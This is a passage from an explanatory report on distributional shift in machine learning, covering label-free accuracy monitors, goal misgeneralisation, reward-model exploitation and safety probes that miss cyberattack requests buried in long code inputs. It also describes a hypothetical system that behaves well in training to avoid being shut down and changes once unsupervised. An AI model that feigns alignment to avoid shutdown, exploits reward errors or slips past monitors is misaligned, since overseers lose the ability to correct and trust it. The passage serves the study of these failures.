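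The same change in inputs can affect a model's error rate very differently depending on the type of shift. In the earlier spam example, a filter marks every message with a certain word as spam, and the share of messages with that word rises from 5.6% to 14.6%. Under covariate shift, the filter's error rate is about 19%, close to the 18% in training. If the rise instead comes from label shift, with spam going from 20% to 70% of messages, the error rate is about 57%, because the filter misses four-fifths of spam and far more of the messages are now spam.

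### Estimating harm from confidence and disagreement

A method that estimates accuracy without labels must therefore assume something about the shift. Garg and colleagues assume that the relation between confidence and errors also holds in deployment. Their method sets a confidence threshold on labelled data from the training distribution so that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate on that data. It then estimates the deployment error rate as the share of deployment inputs below that threshold. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method would give the same estimate in worlds A and B.

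*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) presents a test that declares a model suitable only if there is strong evidence that its accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. On satellite images, the test detected falls of more than 3% with 100% accuracy. It relies on estimated probabilities that each prediction is correct, and these must still be right on average in deployment. Pouget et al. note that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about the shift.

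*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that looks for disagreement among plausible models. Several models may fit the training data equally well and still differ on new inputs. An increase in disagreement suggests that some of them are making more errors, possibly including the deployed one. However, disagreement can also rise when the models make as many errors as before but on different inputs from one another.

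The method trains a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible parameters instead of a single set. It repeatedly draws small batches of held-out inputs from the training distribution. For each batch, it samples many sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. In deployment, it computes the same rate for new inputs and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded rates.

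Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower performance. They compared it with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during deployment, and with the test on classifier outputs. The detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs were:

| Data | D3M | Detectron | Classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38%, 25%, 69% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
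| A newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 40%, 45%, 74% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 7%, 5%, 12% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89%, 93%, 99% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 16%, 38%, 87% |

D3M usually performed somewhat worse than Detectron but is easier to run. Its results on heart disease varied widely between runs, which may explain why its detection rate fell from 38% to 25% with more data.

D3M was also tested on hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to patients from other age groups, its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives.

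The theoretical guarantee covers an idealised version that searches all models with low training error. It applies to tasks with two classes and assumes that the labelling rule stays the same, which excludes world B. Given enough data, this version detects a harmful shift with high probability if the largest disagreement is greater in deployment than in training. If the plausible models disagree as much on training inputs as on deployment inputs, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many new inputs arrive. This failure is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

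The guarantee concerns disagreement, and its link to accuracy is weaker. The proof that a rise in disagreement implies a fall in accuracy requires a rise of at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's error in training and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs differs between p0(x) and p*(x). The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement cannot rise by more than κ. No real shift can meet the condition, so an alarm from D3M is evidence that accuracy has fallen but does not prove it.

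### Using knowledge of the data pipeline

Sometimes developers can find out what caused a shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the data. Its example is a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening may drop because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault records zeros for active users, whose risk of cancelling is the same as before. In the second case, p(y|x) changes for the recorded x although the users have not changed.

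Importance weighting handles only the first case well. When users really listened less, its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was off by 0.01. When the database fault caused the drop, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that performance had not changed.

Leest and colleagues use records from the data pipeline, such as whether a database lookup succeeded, to identify faults. They reproduce each fault in old, labelled data, weight those data to match the current population, and measure the model's performance on them. This generally gave better estimates of current performance than correcting for the faults or the population change alone. However, the faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that developers had identified them correctly. In a 12-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance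 in week 8, when the observed cancellation rate nearly doubled.

### Adding a few true labels

Only labels from deployment can distinguish world A from world B, but a monitor may need just a few. Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring, from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combines them with labels predicted by another model. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

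predicted error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − predicted error) on labelled inputs

Suppose the predicted labels imply an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, they imply 9%, but the true rate is 14%. Adding this 5-point gap to the 10% gives an estimate of 15%. This correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the predicted labels are poor, though better predictions make it more precise.

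The monitor tracks the average error since deployment began. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, whatever kind of shift occurs. This guarantee requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of current traffic, so user complaints alone are not enough. In world B, the labellers would also have to apply the new rule.

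The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step, and by default allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. On images with increasing noise, the true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method without labels never raised one. When a language model received harder questions from step 200, the average crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Predicted labels from stronger models shortened the delay.

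Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. After 1,000 steps with a 5% error rate, a sudden jump to 25% would take another 333 steps to raise the average to 10%, even if the monitor had every true label.

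## Distributional shift as a safety problem

Detecting a shift late matters most when a model's errors do harm before anyone can correct them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential early account, lists distributional shift as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a fictional cleaning robot. The robot could do a lot of damage in an office if it has learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors, and it might try to wash a pet with soap if it has never seen one.

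Amodei and colleagues assume that developers have plenty of labelled data from p0 and little or none from p*. They require that the model often perform well on p* and detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human help. Speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings met neither requirement, because they made many errors on noisy speech and were often highly confident in those errors.

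Confident errors are dangerous because people often use a model's confidence to decide which outputs to check. A wrong diagnosis may go unreviewed if the classifier assigns it high confidence. An automated controller could overload a power grid if it wrongly calculates, with high confidence, that a region is short of power. Safety checks can fail in the same way. If a robot relies on a trained vision system to confirm that its route is clear, the system may be wrong in unfamiliar surroundings without triggering any warning.

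### Alternatives to the covariate shift assumption

Amodei and colleagues describe importance weighting as one option, but they call the covariate shift assumption "very strong" and "untestable". They consider its untestability especially serious for safety, because it may lead to silent failures if the assumption is false.

Some other assumptions are easier to test. In the earlier spam example, label shift implies that between 2% and 20% of all messages contain the word, because it appears in 2% of ordinary messages and 20% of spam. If 30% contain it, we can tell without labels that the assumption is false. However, methods built on such assumptions usually model how the inputs arise, and they are even more fragile when that model is misspecified.

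Partially specified models make assumptions about only some aspects of the data. For example, a model might assume only that y = βx + v, where the noise v averages zero at every x. A developer can then estimate β without knowing anything else about the noise, and the result gives the lowest squared error of any prediction rule even if p(x) changes. This assumption is weaker than covariate shift because the spread of the noise may differ in deployment. But the average y for each x must still be the same, and the developer cannot confirm that from unlabelled inputs either.

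Another option is to train on several distributions, in the hope that a model that does well on all of them will also do well on a new one. Amodei and colleagues report that one of them had seen this work in speech recognition, but they still recommend stress-testing such models on data very different from anything in training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses what a system should do once it detects a shift, a question it describes as mostly unexplored. The system could ask a person, but it may not be clear what to ask, and there may be no time. It could switch to a conservative policy that keeps it within reach of a safe state. A system that can act on its environment may also be able to gather information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room.

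### An early test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of distributional shift for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent has to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into lava. It gains 50 points at the goal and loses one point per step. The safe path across the lava stays in the same place throughout training, then moves up or down by one cell in the test.

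Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the test, Rainbow scored an average of −72.5 and A2C an average of −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

This was covariate shift without overlap. The right move in each layout was fixed, but the test layouts never occurred in training. Leike and colleagues trained the agents on a single layout because training on many would have made the test much easier. The agents used very small networks, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

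### Does a fixed rule keep a system safe?

The covariate shift assumption suggests an argument for trusting a well-trained system:

1. The right behaviour in each situation is fixed.
2. Deployment only brings new situations, or a new mix of familiar ones.
3. The model has learned the right behaviour.
4. Therefore, the model will behave correctly in deployment.

The argument's conclusion follows if "learned" means that the model behaves correctly in every possible situation, but good results on training data cannot establish that. If "learned" means only that the model behaves correctly in training situations, which developers can test, the conclusion doesn't follow.

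Goal misgeneralisation shows how large this gap can be. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

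In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data fit both "go to the yellow object" and "go to the line", so designers who wanted the agent to go to lines would have got the wrong behaviour even though every reward in training was correct.

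In CoinRun, only the levels changed and the coin was still the right target, so the agent failed under pure covariate shift. As in Ben-David and colleagues' proof, two rules agreed on the training inputs but disagreed on new ones.

After a distributional shift, an agent that keeps its abilities can do more damage than one that breaks down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it could follow a partner that knew the order. It got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards.

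Shah and colleagues also consider a hypothetical system with an undesired goal that behaves well in training because its developers might otherwise shut it down. Its training record would be identical to that of a safe system. Even a very small shift could change its behaviour if the shift revealed that the system was no longer supervised. The example shows that training data cannot rule out such a system, but not how likely one is. Shah and colleagues say that many of their actual experiments, which they designed to produce goal misgeneralisation, also do not show how likely it is.

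### When facts and norms change

The assumption that the right behaviour is fixed can also fail. In another hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, a system learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule Alice's social life. She usually meets friends in restaurants, so the data fit both "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers". During the pandemic she prefers video calls, and only the second rule still works.

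As with the smokers' ages earlier, this is concept shift if x contains only Alice's request and covariate shift if x also records whether there is a pandemic. In the second case, the new inputs lie outside the training data. Adding variables to x can therefore keep the right behaviour fixed for each x, but the new inputs then no longer overlap with the training data. Many features of the world never vary during training, and developers are unlikely to list all of them.

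A change in norms, such as a platform reversing one of its rules, can leave the inputs unchanged. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports experiments on systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough. In one test, only p(y|x) changed. At a shift severity of 5%, new labels restored the accuracy of accepted answers to 91%, but the system answered only about half as many inputs. At 10%, it stopped answering altogether. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

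### Shifts that the system causes

So far, p* has not depended on the model's behavior. An agent's inputs depend partly on its actions, so p*(x) differs from one policy to another. Developers may not be able to sample the inputs that a new policy will produce until they let it act.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. The agent's own success, rather than any change to the game, had brought it into situations it had rarely met in training.

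Optimisation can cause a similar shift. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate a system's outputs, then train the system to score well on it. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent can still exploit slight errors in the learned reward in cases where people gave too little feedback.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one answer in 1,000. A system that picks answers at random will choose a wrongly scored answer 0.1% of the time. If it instead generates 1,000 answers and picks the one with the highest score, the probability is

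1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Selection does not change the true quality of any answer, so this is covariate shift. Overlap also holds, but selection has made the wrongly scored answers about 630 times as common. A test of the reward model on 1,000 random answers would include, on average, one of them.

### Broader and continued training

One reply to these objections is that developers can shrink the gap between p0 and p* by training on a broader range of situations in advance and continuing to train on those that arise in use.

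There is good evidence that more varied training and continued training can both reduce goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the game with monsters, an agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept training on levels where the coin had moved and learned to go for the coin, even though it received no reward information on those levels.

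Broad training is difficult because developers have to know which kinds of variety to include. Two percent was enough in CoinRun because the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. Continued training doesn't require this foresight, but it may correct an error only after the harm is done. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that kept learning as it earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As the agent became better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most runs and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers prevented trees from growing back once they were all gone, the loss was permanent.

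### Safety training and unfamiliar prompts

Language models are a harder test of this reply, since they have already learned from an enormous range of text. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied three models with eight or nine billion parameters, in versions without built-in safeguards. They trained each model to favour a safe response over an unsafe one for each of about 7,400 prompts, then tested it on three public collections of harmful requests.

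The shift was measured by training a simple classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random training prompt, was between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three collections. The same method applied to two halves of the training data gave an AUC of 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

They also sorted the prompts by type of harm and compared standard training with a "curriculum" that presents examples from easy to hard:

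| Harm categories | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses, standard | Harmful responses, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each under 5% of training | 14% | 39% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All others | 86% | 61% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Models did worse on categories with few training prompts, but the change in the mix of categories explains only a small part of the problem. If the rates in the table stayed the same, going from the training mix to the test mix would raise harmful responses under standard training from about 18% to 22%. A category's share of the training prompts also didn't reliably predict how models would do on it. Illegal activity made up 26% of training prompts, yet models gave harmful responses to 21.6% of test prompts on it. Child sexual abuse made up 0.9% of training prompts, and the rate of harmful responses was zero.

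The curriculum used the same data and cut harmful responses by about three-quarters in both groups, so the training examples alone did not determine how the models would respond to new prompts. Broader safety training seems to help, because the original models, with their safeguards intact, gave very few harmful responses.

The classifier shows that p(x) changed substantially, but it does not show that p(y|x) stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues selected training responses using a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. The test prompts also covered topics such as political campaigning and unqualified professional advice. The standard for an acceptable response may therefore have changed too, in which case the shift is broader than covariate shift.

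### Safety checks on long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of covariate shift. It studies activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states, as a way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes learned only from relatively short inputs. One test placed harmful requests among large amounts of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words).

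| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A harmful request is just as harmful when code surrounds it, so the right answer stayed the same and only the inputs changed. The new inputs fell outside the range of the training data, because the standard probe had not been trained on inputs this long. A probe that misses an attack gives no warning, which is the silent failure that Amodei and colleagues feared.

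The cause is how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. If it averages them, a short request has almost no influence on the result for a very long input. The redesigned probe averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest result. Using high scores can also cause errors, as in one variant that caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs.

These results support the reply about broader training. Including long inputs in training nearly eliminated the misses, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Gemini 2.5 Flash did fairly well with instructions alone, which suggests that broad pretraining helps, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

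Kramár and colleagues also tested a system in which the probe classified most inputs and passed the uncertain ones, those with intermediate scores, to a language model. Passing on 8% of inputs gave a lower estimated error than either detector alone, although the margin of error was wide. This system cannot catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

### Teaching the intended rule in advance

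Before fine-tuning a model, developers can also try to influence how it will generalise. In alignment midtraining, they train it on many documents about the rules or motives it should have. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tests whether this fills the gaps that fine-tuning leaves.

In the main setting, a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest-crew rule led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later cases, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

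They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the correct answer was the cheapest crew even though the charter required a different one. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as the version from the first experiment did, so asking it about its rules would not have revealed the change.

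If the charter is taken as the intended rule, the test with the original examples is a case of covariate shift without overlap. The 164 replacements add concept shift between the fine-tuning data and the intended use, because their answers contradict the charter. They also left "choose the cheapest crew" as the only one of the two rules that fit all the fine-tuning examples. The replacements reversed the model's choice, whereas a similar share of informative examples in CoinRun had corrected the agent's goal.

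In a further experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining on documents that covered the other two raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing examples. Because the charter stayed the same, the test is close to covariate shift relative to the fine-tuning data.

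Most of these results come from one invented setting and a single training run per condition, and leading developers may have better methods. Other evidence is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which similar training improved behaviour on new tasks and the gains could survive later reinforcement learning, and work at OpenAI in which the effects tended to disappear when models later learned to reason.
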